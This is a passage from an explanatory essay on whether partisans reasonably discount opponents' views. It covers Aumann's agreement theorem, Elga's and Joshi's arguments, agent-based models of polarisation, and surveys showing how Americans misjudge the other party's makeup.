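| Different parties, same view on abortion, no records shown | Discount | No discount | Discount |
| Different parties, same view on abortion, equally good records | Discount | No discount | No discount |
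| Same party, different views on abortion, equally good records | No discount | Discount | No discount |

The election experiment lacked a neutral comparison, which advisers with no party label would provide. Giving some participants larger prizes would help distinguish dislike from habit, since people should be less willing to indulge a dislike when they have more to lose. Repeated feedback should weaken a habit even if the prizes stay small.

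Participants should also bet on whether each adviser's next answer will be right. If someone expects an adviser from the other party to be as accurate as one from their own, but still gives that adviser's opinion less weight, they aren't acting on a belief about competence. Someone who bets less on the adviser from the other party, despite an equally good record, may be acting on a sincere but biased belief.

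Varying the order in which people receive information could show why they think opponents are less competent. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that someone who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same conclusion in whatever order the evidence arrives. They randomly varied both the partisanship of real endorsements for ballot propositions and when participants learned about them. A similar experiment with advisers could show half of the participants an adviser's party before the adviser's record, and the other half the party afterwards. If people who saw the party first rated the same counter-partisan's ability lower, their reaction to the label would have affected how they read the record.

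## Whether it is reasonable to discount the other side

Some participants in these experiments discounted their opponents because of false beliefs about their competence. But discounting can be reasonable, since some people are less reliable than others. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when it is, often starting from a theorem that seems to leave little room for lasting disagreement.

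### Why rational people should end up agreeing

*Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), by the mathematician Robert Aumann, proves that if two rational people have the same priors, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Priors are the probabilities people would assign before seeing any evidence, and posteriors are the probabilities they assign afterwards. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen quite different evidence and don't share it.

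Suppose two people consider every degree of bias in a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, while the other sees tails and thinks the chance is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they don't know how many tosses the other has made, they may take longer to agree, because someone could reach 2/3 after one head or after three heads in four tosses. But if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they will eventually agree.

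Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Another of Aumann's examples can be put as a game with a four-sided die, in which Maria and Tom estimate the chance that it has landed on 1 or 4. Maria learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Tom learns only whether it is a 4. The die lands on 1. Maria says 1/2, while Tom, who knows only that it isn't a 4, says 1/3. Each could have predicted the other's answer, yet they disagree.

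Maria saw a low number, so she learns nothing new about it from Tom's answer. If she had seen a high one, she would now know it was a 3, and her estimate would drop to zero. When she says 1/2 again, Tom can rule out the 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof generalises this. Maria's probability is common knowledge, so it must be the same in every situation consistent with what she and Tom commonly know. It therefore equals the average over those situations, which is the probability of the claim given only their common knowledge. The same is true of Tom's probability, so if they have the same priors, the two probabilities are equal.

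Democrats and Republicans have disagreed openly for decades, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for them. Aumann suggested that people might have different priors, or might suspect each other of systematic errors, such as disregarding unpleasant information. Even an unfounded suspicion can be enough to sustain disagreement. Lederman shows in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that two people can share a prior and update on it correctly, yet still openly disagree because these facts are not common knowledge between them.

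A difference in information doesn't fully explain a lasting, open disagreement. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Ingroup Deference*, gives the example of Sikh scholars, who presumably know the arguments about Sikhism better than most people do. They still shouldn't dismiss everyone else as uninformed, because the fact that most people find Sikhism too implausible to study is also evidence. Similarly, a Democrat who has read more about taxes than most Republicans can't ignore their opinions for that reason alone. If Republicans know how much the Democrat has read and still disagree, then to discount them the Democrat has to suppose that they start from worse assumptions or reason less well.

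### Opponents who seem wrong about related questions

A person might reach that conclusion about an opponent by looking at the opponent's other opinions. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) first considers two friends who think they are equally good at judging races and disagree about who won one. If each could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements each could conclude, without checking any results, that they had been right about 70 times and were therefore the better judge. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that each should be only 50% confident.

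Under Elga's equal weight view, people who discover a disagreement should judge how likely they are to be right without relying on their reasoning about the disputed question. That likelihood need not be 50%. For example, someone who knows that a friend can't think clearly in hot weather can reasonably favour their own answer when the two disagree on a hot day.

Elga then imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have already discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of this. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, however clever and well informed Beth is.

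Ann could even reasonably treat Beth's opinion as evidence for the opposite view. Suppose Ann is 70% sure of her view on abortion but, judging by the related questions, expects Beth to be right in only 20% of their disagreements. If Ann then learns that Beth disagrees, she should become 80% sure.

But Beth can reason the same way about Ann. Elga discusses a similar problem in which two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280. The first friend can reasonably reject $280 as absurd. But if the second finds $28 just as absurd, and each has been wrong about half the time in such disputes before, both should go back to giving themselves a 50% chance of being right. Political opponents often find each other's views absurd too, but they can rarely check who is right, so they have no agreed record of who usually is.

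Elga's argument also applies only to questions connected to those the two sides already disagree about. Beth's views about souls may be a reason to doubt her on abortion, but not on whether a cardiologist warned against the keto diet. So the argument can't justify the discount Zhang and Rand found when Democrats judged headlines with little or no political content.

### Trusting people who share one's values

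Another defence of discounting the other side is that people can have good reason to trust their own. Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that giving more credence to members of one's own party is not always a fault. As Woodard summarises the reasoning in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, voters can't study every issue themselves, so they have to rely on somebody, and a person's party is a sign of that person's values. The philosopher Neil Levy adds that people judge sources by their benevolence as well as their competence, and tend to see those who share their politics as benevolent towards them.

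A 2024 paper in the journal *Social Epistemology*, *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs*, applies this to health policy. A voter who cares most about equal access to health care will judge policies by how much they do for equal access. An expert who shares that aim is more likely to recommend what the voter would choose after studying the subject. An equally knowledgeable expert with other aims might honestly recommend something else.

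This is a good reason to prefer co-partisans' advice about what to support, but a weaker reason to prefer their estimates of facts, such as the unemployment rate. On factual questions, a speaker's values matter mainly if they tempt the speaker to mislead. The paper argues that this temptation is greatest on the most polarised topics, so people who want the truth should be most wary of opponents on those topics.

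However, the same paper describes two objections. Politicians who make a false public statement also mislead their own supporters, which gives them a reason to be careful. The philosopher Alex Worsnip also points out that people on one's own side can be exploitative. They may even find it easier to exploit their supporters, who are less suspicious. In most of the experiments on estimates and factual questions, the advisers were earlier participants who had recorded their own answers and had little reason to deceive anyone.

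The paper also offers a possible explanation for why people preferred politically similar sources when sorting meaningless shapes. Participants might have expected people who shared their values to take a trivial task more seriously and be less likely to deceive them. But Marks and colleagues had shown participants how accurate each source was, so participants had little need to guess at the sources' motives.

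Woodard mainly objects that people often get their values from their party instead of choosing a party that fits their values. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky, whose research the 2024 paper cites, studied people whose position on an issue no longer matched their party's. In 53% of cases they changed their position, and in only 28% did they change party. If people adopt their party's values, sharing those values is not independent evidence that the party deserves trust. But Levendusky measured positions on issues, which people might change while keeping their deeper values.

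### Knowing how one's own side reached its view

People may also have better evidence about why their own group believes something. In Trammell's example, half of a population are sceptics, whose prior for some claim is 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, whose prior is 1/2. Everyone knows that a researcher has investigated the claim. The research had a 1/10 chance of finding evidence that should raise anyone's probability by 1/6, a 1/10 chance of finding evidence that should lower it by 1/6, and an 8/10 chance of finding nothing useful. The researcher now puts the probability at 1/2.

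An outside observer can't tell how the researcher got there. The researcher may be a sceptic who found supporting evidence, since 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, or an enthusiast who found nothing. Sceptics and enthusiasts are equally common, but finding nothing was eight times as likely as finding supporting evidence. The observer should therefore think there is a 1/9 chance that the researcher found support, and should raise their own probability by:

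1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54

This is less than two percentage points. An insider who knows what happened should move by the full 1/6 or not at all.

| What the observer knows | Sceptical observer, starting at 1/3 | Enthusiastic observer, starting at 1/2 |
|--|--|--|
| Only that the researcher ended at 1/2 | 19/54, about 35% | 28/54, about 52% |
| The researcher was a sceptic who found support | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The researcher was an enthusiast who found nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 |

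The insider moves further because they know that evidence changed the researcher's mind, not because they assume their own group is more intelligent or has better priors. The same kind of knowledge can also be a reason to trust one's own group less. Trammell belongs to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good. He gives extra weight to its forecasts of rapid economic growth from AI because he thinks they came mainly from research, but less weight to its favourable view of polyamory, which he attributes to the kind of people who join.

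In the comments, a reader suggested giving the group more weight if its unusual beliefs have often turned out to be right. Trammell replied that outsiders can see the group's record too, so its members need some further reason to think outsiders have misjudged it. He also notes that inside information can explain a lasting disagreement only if it isn't worth the effort for outsiders to learn it.

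That condition may be easier to meet in a small community than in a large political party, whose debates are mostly public. Partisans who look into their party's history may also find that a position came from a popular leader or a bargain between interest groups, which would be a reason to trust it less.

### Being right about everything

One argument against confident partisanship starts from the fact that the parties disagree on many unrelated questions. *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (Joshi, 2020) lists nine claims about subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage. An opinion on one doesn't seem to commit anyone to an opinion on the others. Yet Joshi cites a survey of 406 people in which a single left-right dimension accounted for 44% of the variation in their answers. Opinions on the minimum wage and on whether police unfairly target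 African Americans correlated at 0.44, slightly more strongly than male students' height and weight typically do.

Partisans who think their own side is right about all these questions must think the other side is wrong about all of them. Joshi compares this to a difficult physics quiz with two options for each question. Physicists would get most answers right, while other people would guess and get about half right. Their ignorance would not lead them to the wrong answer every time.

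Suppose a group answers ten independent yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each. The chance that all ten answers are wrong is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The table shows how this chance changes with the group's accuracy.

| Chance of getting each question right | Chance of getting all ten wrong |
|--|--|
| 60% | about 1 in 9,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 30% | about 1 in 35 |
| 10% | about 1 in 3 |

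Ignorance alone is therefore a poor explanation for a group being uniformly wrong. Uniform error is likely only if something repeatedly steers the group towards the wrong answer. Joshi calls such a group anti-reliable, whereas a group that only guesses is unreliable.

Joshi considers several things that might make one party anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than chance. Low intelligence would explain guessing but not consistent error, and neither side has a clear advantage in intelligence. Conservatives are more sceptical of experts on climate change, but they often agree with economists more than liberals do. Both sides interpret data in ways that suit their politics.

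The explanation Joshi finds most promising comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that conservatives care more than liberals about loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that these concerns lead conservatives astray on many issues, and a conservative could say that liberals miss important moral truths. Either could be right, but they would need to defend their view of morality without assuming the political conclusions in dispute. Joshi also doubts the evidence for the difference. Haidt's questionnaire measures concern for sanctity partly with a statement about the value of chastity, and liberals might show more concern if they were asked about the environment.

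Joshi concludes that partisans who can't explain why the other side would be so consistently wrong should be less confident in their own views. The reason for doubt gets stronger as the number of unrelated questions dividing the parties grows and as each side's opinions cluster more closely.

### Mistaking ignorance for anti-reliability

Anti-reliable people can seem more common than they are because ignorant people get nearly every open question wrong. Someone who knows no geography will probably fail to name the capital of Australia, Mongolia or Peru. But the same person will get about half the answers right on a quiz of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Many political disputes are about whether to do something, so a record of failing open questions is no reason to believe the opposite of what someone says in those disputes.

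The distinction matters in a debate about unwelcome agreement. Suppose someone believes that refugees commit more crime than other residents, then learns that white nationalists believe it too. The philosopher Joshua Blanchard suggests that this could be evidence that the belief is false, or that the person reached it in a faulty way. Levy emphasises the second possibility. If racism led the nationalists to this belief, a hidden bias might have led the other person to it too.

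Critics reply that believing the opposite of what the nationalists think would work only if the nationalists were wrong more often than right. Suppose refugees commit less crime than other residents. The nationalists would be wrong that refugees commit more crime, but right that refugees do not commit exactly the same amount. Someone who reversed both opinions would correct one error and make another. To know which opinions to reverse, they would already need to know a good deal about refugees and crime.

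Levy's worry about hidden bias is more plausible, but how seriously someone should take it depends on how common the bias is among people like them. For example, drunk people often overestimate how attractive they are, but that gives a sober person no reason to doubt their opinion of their own looks.

Some people really are anti-reliable, meaning that they are right less often than chance. A person who rejects whatever scientists say will usually be wrong about science, though it is simpler to ask the scientists than to reverse that person's opinions. People can also be anti-reliable without knowing it. *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* (Joshi, 2024) gives the example of two medieval doctors trying to cure the plague. Both may do worse than chance, yet each may have good reason to think that they and their colleague do better than chance, so if they disagree, each should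 become somewhat less confident.

An opponent may also seem anti-reliable simply because they want different things. When a Republican president nominates a judge, a Democrat can reasonably expect to dislike the judge's rulings. The Democrat is assuming that the president is good at choosing judges Republicans will like, not that the president is bad at choosing judges.

### Replies to the ten-question argument

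One reply to Joshi is that the disputed questions may not be independent. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of the Moon's gravity will get many calculations for a landing wrong. If the answers to ten political questions followed from five principles, a group that guessed at the principles would get all ten wrong 1 time in 32. With two principles, it would do so 1 time in 4.

Joshi accepts that religion may connect opinions on abortion and same-sex marriage, but doubts that a few principles can connect opinions on all the issues. Two people whose main goal is to help the poor could disagree about the minimum wage because they disagree about whether it destroys jobs. Whether it does has little to do with whether affirmative action helps the students it is meant for. Even if five principles explained all the issues, a partisan would still have to explain why the other side was wrong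 about all five.

Elga's argument also depends on how closely the questions are connected. If abortion is closely connected to other questions on which Ann thinks Beth is wrong, Ann has a reason to discount Beth's view, and it would not be surprising if Beth were wrong about all of them. If the questions are unconnected, Beth's supposed mistakes about some give Ann little reason to distrust her on the rest. Elga's defence of discounting is therefore stronger for clusters of related moral questions than for the whole range of issues that divide the parties.

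Another reply concerns how the questions were chosen. Hedden points out in *The Rational Partisan* that the parties agree about many things, such as that interracial marriage should be legal, but people stop thinking of such questions as political. Suppose one party is right about 99% of all questions and the other guesses. They will agree on about half of the questions, and where they disagree, the guessing party will be wrong 99% of the time, even though it does no worse than chance overall. The figure of 1 in 1,024 therefore applies to questions chosen without regard to where the parties disagree.

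This shows that one party could be wrong about every disputed question without being anti-reliable, but only if the other party is extraordinarily accurate. If both are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they are equally likely to be right about any question on which they disagree. The chance that a particular party is right about all of ten such questions is again 1 in 1,024.

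Hedden also argues that belonging to a cluster of opinion can be a sign of being right. In his model, some people think independently and are right more than half the time on each question, while others copy all the opinions of a randomly chosen leader. If independent thinkers are right 60% of the time, only about 6 in 1,000 will answer all ten of ten questions correctly. But any other particular set of answers is even rarer, so in a large population the people who are right about everything form a cluster. The leaders' followers form other clusters. Someone whose opinions match one of two clusters has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, compared with 0.6% for an independent thinker picked at random.

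Even so, the model gives partisans no reason to dismiss the other side. Someone who knows only that there are two clusters should become almost certain of the answers the clusters share, but only about 50% confident in either cluster's answer where they differ. Hedden also accepts that the cluster around the truth may be small and need not be either main party.

Partisans can reasonably be more confident than that if they have evidence about the questions themselves, such as good studies of how minimum wages affect employment. According to Hedden, they could also examine how they formed their opinions, since someone who thought independently is more likely to be in the cluster around the truth. But people may be poor judges of whether they thought independently. In experiments by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, which Joshi quotes, participants' attitudes to a social policy depended almost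 entirely on their party's position. They denied that their party had influenced them, but expected parties to influence other people, especially their opponents.

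## Models of groups that trust each other less as they disagree more

Discounting an opposing group's opinions could matter more if everybody does it for years than it does in one conversation. When two people distrust each other's evidence, they may drift further apart, which gives them more reason to distrust each other. Experiments are too short to follow this process across a population, so researchers simulate it on computers. The simulated people, called agents, learn from one another by simple rules, and researchers vary the rules to see how the outcome changes.

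### Distrust that grows with disagreement

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) starts from a dispute about Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and treat patients for much longer, while most think these patients have something else. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall asked whether distrust alone could sustain such a dispute, even if everyone was honest and nobody preferred a particular answer.

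Their agents choose between two options, which one can think of as treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and the agents have to find out which. In fact, B is better. Each agent starts with a random level of confidence that B is better, and then the same steps repeat:

1. Agents who are more than 50% confident in B try it a fixed number of times. The others use A.
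2. Everyone sees everyone else's results.
3. Everyone revises their confidence in B, giving less credence to results from agents whose confidence is further from their own.

A's success rate is already known, so using it teaches nobody anything. Because doubters use A, they produce no evidence about B and can learn about it only from believers.

An agent who fully trusted a result would apply Bayes' rule. For results that an agent does not fully trust, O'Connor and Weatherall use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

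new P(H) = P(H | E) × Q + P(H | not E) × (1 − Q)

Here H is the claim that B is better, and E is the reported result. P(H | E) is how confident the listener would be in H if the result really occurred, and P(H | not E) is how confident they would be if it did not. Q is the probability, in the listener's eyes, that the report is accurate. It depends on how much the two agents disagree:

Q = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

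The distance d is the difference between the two agents' confidence in H, m sets how quickly distrust grows with distance, and P(E) is how likely the listener thought the result was before hearing the report. If the agents agree completely, Q is 1 and the listener accepts the result. Once d × m reaches 1, Q equals P(E), so the listener finds the result no more likely than before and is treating the report as noise. With m = 2, this happens once the agents are 50 percentage points apart.

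In a second version of the model, d × m can rise above 1, although Q cannot fall below zero. When d × m is above 1, the listener considers a result less likely because this particular agent reported it.

Suppose that B works either 60% or 40% of the time, that m = 2, and that a listener is 30% confident that B is better. Another agent reports that B worked in 7 out of 10 cases. A listener who fully trusted the report would become 68% confident. The table shows how confident the listener becomes when trust falls with disagreement.

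| Reporting agent's confidence in B | Gap between the agents | Listener's new confidence, first version | Listener's new confidence, second version |
|--|--|--|--|
| 60% | 30 points | 45% | 45% |
| 70% | 40 points | 38% | 38% |
| 80% | 50 points | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 60 points | 30% | 26% |

O'Connor and Weatherall use the case in the first row to explain how a gap can grow. The reporting agent trusts their own result, so their confidence rises from 60% to 88%, while the listener's rises from 30% to 45%. Both move towards the truth, but the gap between them widens from 30 points to 43, so the listener will trust the next report less. If the listener had fully trusted the first report, the gap would have shrunk to 20 points.

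### When the camps become permanent

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents, running each combination of settings 1,000 times. When agents fully trusted one another, every community ended in agreement, usually on the truth. When agents ignored others who disagreed with them too much, 50% of the simulations ended with stable camps, 40% with everyone right and 10% with everyone wrong. A single lasting dissenter counted as a camp. These percentages depend on the chosen settings, so they don't estimate how often real communities split.

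In a stable split, the believers are more than 99% confident in B, while the doubters are at 50% or below and too far from them in belief to learn from them. This can happen only if agents completely ignore others whose beliefs differ enough from their own. With m = 1.1, an agent who is 4% confident ignores one who is 99% confident, so a permanent split is possible. With m = 1, all agents keep some influence over one another, and they always agreed eventually, but took two or three times as long as agents who fully trusted one another. Other formulas gave similar results, though when influence became tiny without reaching zero, agreement could take so long that the camps were permanent in practice.

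Whether partisans ignore their opponents or only discount them could therefore make a large difference to a society. In the 2020 election experiment, people gave counter-partisans' predictions only slightly less weight than co-partisans'. In a model like this one, a discount that stayed that small would slow agreement but not prevent it. But almost all of those predictions were fairly close to the participant's own, so the experiment could not show whether people stop listening to opponents who disagree with them much more.

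Greater distrust also left more agents with the false belief, even though every report was honest. Communities split less often when B was much better than A, because strong evidence raised confidence quickly. With enough distrust, though, almost all communities still split.

The second version of the model usually produced worse results. Splits were slightly more common, and reports from confident believers pushed the doubters below 1% confidence. Some of these doubters might have learned from moderate agents, but their reaction against the most confident ones outweighed what they learned.

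O'Connor and Weatherall allow that it can be reasonable to trust some people less than others. They imagine an uncle who says he has documents proving that Hillary Clinton had 46 journalists killed, and who also believes that quartz in the ground aligns people's auras. It seems sensible to ignore his documents. Their model contains no liars or incompetent researchers, so distrust can only do harm in it. In a model by Holman and Bruner, which they cite, one agent produces biased evidence, and the others learn better if they can discount it.

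But disagreement is a crude way of spotting such people. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest instead distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from those of most other sources, which is harder but less likely to split a community. For Lyme disease, they suggest that independent researchers review the evidence, since each side might trust people whose views are closer to its own.

The agents in this model disagree about only one question. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) models agents who hold beliefs about several questions and trust each other less the more they disagree across all of them. Two agents who disagree about one question may then learn less from each other about another, much as readers in the trade experiment were less persuaded by speakers whose views on abortion they rejected.

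### Distrust that depends on group identity

O'Connor and Weatherall's agents have no party or other label, and their camps emerge from disagreement. Steiglechner, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Social identity bias and communication network clustering interact to shape patterns of opinion dynamics*, instead put each agent in one of two visible groups, such as young and old people discussing climate change. A listener hears a blurred version of what another agent thinks:

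perceived opinion = αx + (1 − α)U

Here x is the speaker's actual opinion, described by how much support they give to each possible position. U is a uniform opinion, which gives every position equal support. α measures how much of the speaker's opinion reaches the listener, and it can be lower for outgroup speakers.

Suppose there are only two positions and an opponent is 90% in favour and 10% against. If α = 0.2, the listener perceives support of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, with 42% against. If α = 0, the listener perceives 50% on each side, whatever the opponent thinks.

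The listener then multiplies their own support for each position by the perceived support, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Someone who started 40% in favour would move to 86% if α were 1, but only to 48% if α were 0.2. If α were 0, they would stay at 40%, because they would treat the opponent's opinion as noise. A negative α would make that opinion an anti-signal, but Steiglechner and colleagues did not simulate that case.

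They simulated societies of 100 agents, who had on average eight contacts in their own group and two in the other. Initial opinions were unrelated to group membership. In the biased societies, α was 0.75 for the ingroup and 0.25 for the outgroup, while in the unbiased societies shown here it was 0.5 for both. The researchers also used two kinds of network: clustered, where an agent's contacts mostly knew one another, and random, where contacts were scattered across the whole society. The table shows how often societies reached agreement within 5,000 steps.

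| Type of network | Unbiased agents | Biased agents |
|--|--|--|
| Random | 96% | 72% |
| Clustered | 22% | 42% |

Opinions spread quickly in random networks, and bias helped each group settle on its own view before the two groups could converge. Agents then heard mostly from others who agreed with them, became more certain and stopped responding to the other group.

In clustered networks, distance was the main obstacle to agreement. Unbiased agents formed local pockets of opinion that included members of both groups, and pockets on opposite sides of the network had little contact. Biased agents paid less attention to outgroup neighbours and more to ingroup contacts, who linked them to the rest of their group, and this broke up the local pockets. Once one group agreed internally, it could pull the other towards its view.

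The second result depends on conditions that American parties may not meet. Bias no longer helped if agents almost completely ignored the outgroup, or if at least nine of their ten contacts were in their own group. It also stopped helping if the groups' initial opinions differed enough, for example if 70% of one group and 30% of the other started on the same side of an issue. Democrats and Republicans often differ by at least that much on the issues that divide them.

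This model also has no true answer for the agents to find, so their agreement doesn't indicate accuracy. Steiglechner and colleagues mention a model by Fazelpour and Steel that has a true answer and agents who distrust information from the outgroup. In that model too, the network determined whether distrust helped or harmed the community's performance.

### One group ignoring another

Distrust can be one-sided. In *Those Who Know Better*, Wu (2023) modelled communities in which a dominant group ignores evidence from a marginalised group, while the marginalised group listens to everyone. Wu first published the model in a journal article, *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (2022). The agents face the same choice between A and B as in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, but their trust depends on group membership instead of disagreement.

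The group that the others ignored had more evidence to learn from, so its members discovered more often and sooner than the dominant group that B was better. Some simulations ended with this marginalised group right and the dominant group wrong. The reverse could not last, because the marginalised group would have learned from the dominant group's results.

The marginalised group usually discovered the truth more often than agents in a community where everyone listened to everyone. When early tests of B happen to go badly, a community that shares all its results may abandon B too soon. The dominant group sees fewer results, so it may miss the bad ones and keep testing B. The marginalised group sees these later tests and can correct the mistake of abandoning B. This advantage disappeared in some of the easiest problems, where agents learned the answer within a few rounds.

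The community as a whole learned the truth less often and more slowly than one in which everyone listened. Wu therefore does not recommend ignoring anyone, and considers it an injustice to the people ignored.

Wu also simulated a dominant group that discounted the other group's evidence without ignoring it. Both groups then always ended up with the same belief, as in O'Connor and Weatherall's model when everyone kept some influence. The marginalised group still reached the truth sooner.

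These advantages require access to the dominant group's evidence. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a blog discussion of Wu's work, the philosopher Kevin Zollman points out that a group shut out of education may lack that access, in which case the model does not apply.

Political parties also fit the model imperfectly because each may discount the other. If both ignored each other completely, they would become two separate communities, and in these models smaller communities discover the truth less often. If only one ignored the other, the side that listened would benefit. The experiments on advice have produced conflicting results about which American party discounts more, so Wu's result gives no reason to think either is better informed.

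### Wanting to differ

In all these models, people move away from their opponents' views only if they distrust the evidence. Eger (2013), in *Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination*, assumes that people want to agree with their ingroup and to hold the opposite of whatever their outgroup thinks. In the simplest version, opinions lie on a scale on which zero is neutral, and a person's next opinion is:

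weighted sum of ingroup opinions − weighted sum of outgroup opinions

The weights add up to 1. Suppose that two parties both favour a policy, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, and that everyone gives their own party a weight of 0.75 and the other party 0.25. The first party moves to 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the second moves to 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. If they keep updating this way, the first party settles at 0.2 and the second at −0.2, so two parties that both favoured the policy end up on opposite sides of it. If the right answer was 0.6, both also end up further from it than they started.

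By contrast, agents who merely ignored the outgroup would have stayed at 0.8 and 0.4. If they had given any positive weight to the outgroup's actual opinion, the two groups would eventually have converged.

Lasting camps of this kind are fragile, however. Eger proves that they require everyone to follow all their contacts within the camp and oppose all their contacts outside it. A single friendship across the divide can bring everybody back to neutral. The camps are more stable if people choose between a few fixed positions by majority, because a few friendships may then be too weak to change anyone's choice.

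The reversals in the trade and charity experiments could come from a wish to be different or from a belief that opponents are usually wrong. Eger's equation predicts the same changes in opinion either way, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Eger also notes that the experiment by Takács and colleagues, which found little sign of such reversals, left out group identity.

*When Pull Turns to Shove* (Sabin-Miller and Abrams, 2020) models agents who move towards opinions close to their own and away from distant ones, and who tolerate less distance in messages from the outgroup. Opinions range from −1 to 1. Agents move away from an ingroup message if it is more than 1.3 from their own view, and from an outgroup message if it is more than 0.8 away. A message at a distance of 1 therefore attracts them if it comes from their own party and repels them if it comes from the other.

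With these settings, the simulated Democrats and Republicans had a spread of opinions similar to that in a survey of American Twitter users. The model also roughly reproduced the result of an experiment in which Republicans became more conservative after a month of seeing liberal tweets. But Sabin-Miller and Abrams lacked the data to estimate the shape of people's reactions or the values of 1.3 and 0.8, so they had to assume them. Models with quite different rules also produce opposing camps, so a good match is weak evidence for these assumptions. To find out which rule people follow, researchers would have to measure how individuals respond to allies and opponents at many distances in opinion.

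### Agents who know what others think

The models also leave out mistakes about what other people believe. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents always know how far apart their beliefs are, whereas real people have to guess. With m = 2, a listener who is 30% confident still learns from someone who is 70% confident. If the listener wrongly thinks the figure is 80%, the apparent gap reaches 50 points and the listener stops learning from that person. People who overestimate their disagreements could therefore stop listening to opponents whose actual views are close enough for them to learn from.

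We cannot tell from the formula with α whether discounting an opponent's opinion makes people wrong about what that opponent believes. In the formula, the listener perceives an opponent who is 90% in favour as only 58% in favour, but the same calculation would describe a listener who knows exactly what the opponent thinks and considers it weak evidence.

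## How wrong people are about what the other side believes

Surveys suggest that many Americans misjudge what the other party believes, often by a wide margin. People make similar mistakes about groups they don't oppose, so part of the error comes from the way they answer survey questions.

A Democrat may misjudge who Republicans are, what they think on average, how much they differ from one another, why they hold their views, or what they think of Democrats. Making one of these errors doesn't imply making the others. For example, a Democrat might know the average Republican's view of immigration but wrongly suppose that nearly all Republicans share it.

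### Who supports each party

In *The Parties in our Heads* (2017), Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to four groups that people associate with that party. On average, participants thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the true figure was about 6%. They thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. Across the eight groups, the average overestimate was 342%.

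Much of that figure comes from rich Republicans, whose share participants estimated at 17 times its true size. Without this group, the average overestimate falls to about 157%. Participants were much closer on some larger groups. For example, they estimated that 40% of Republicans were Southerners, and the true share was 36%.

People also misjudged their own party. Democrats overestimated the four Democratic groups by an average of 20 percentage points, and Republicans overestimated them by 29. Republicans overestimated the Republican groups by 15 points, and Democrats overestimated them by 21.

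### Why small groups seem large

People overestimate the size of small groups even when the question doesn't involve political parties. YouGov found that Americans think 30% of adults are gay or lesbian and 21% are transgender, when the true figures are 3% and 0.6%. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) analyses 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and argues that most researchers have misinterpreted these errors. When people are unsure of a proportion, they shift their answer towards a more typical value, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. They do the same when estimating how many Americans have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

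A simple way to write this uses log odds:

log odds of the answer = w × log odds of the person's best guess + (1 − w) × log odds of a typical value

The weight w is smaller when the person is less sure. If the typical value is 50%, its log odds are zero, so the last term disappears. The table shows what people would say if their best guesses were right but w were 0.3.

| Group | True share | Average estimate | Answer predicted by the formula |
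|--|--|--|--|
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 32% | 31% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 9% | 29% | 33% |
| Democrats in a union | 11% | 39% | 34% |
| Democrats who are black | 24% | 42% | 41% |
| Republicans earning over $250,000 | 2% | 38% | 24% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34% | 42% | 45% |
| Republicans who are Southerners | 36% | 40% | 46% |

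The formula comes within about five points of seven of the eight estimates. But 0.3 is just a value that fits well, so the match doesn't prove that people knew the true shares. It does mean that the average can be far off even when people are mostly unsure rather than misinformed.

Some of the error is harder to explain this way. The estimate for rich Republicans is 14 points higher than the formula predicts. People who followed politics closely should have been surer of their answers, yet they gave higher estimates than other people for seven of the eight groups. Ahler and Sood also ran an experiment in which some participants had to divide each party into categories that added up to 100%. This barely reduced the average error, and participants now estimated that 61% of Republicans were Southerners, which is too high to be the result of shifting a correct guess of 36% towards 50%.

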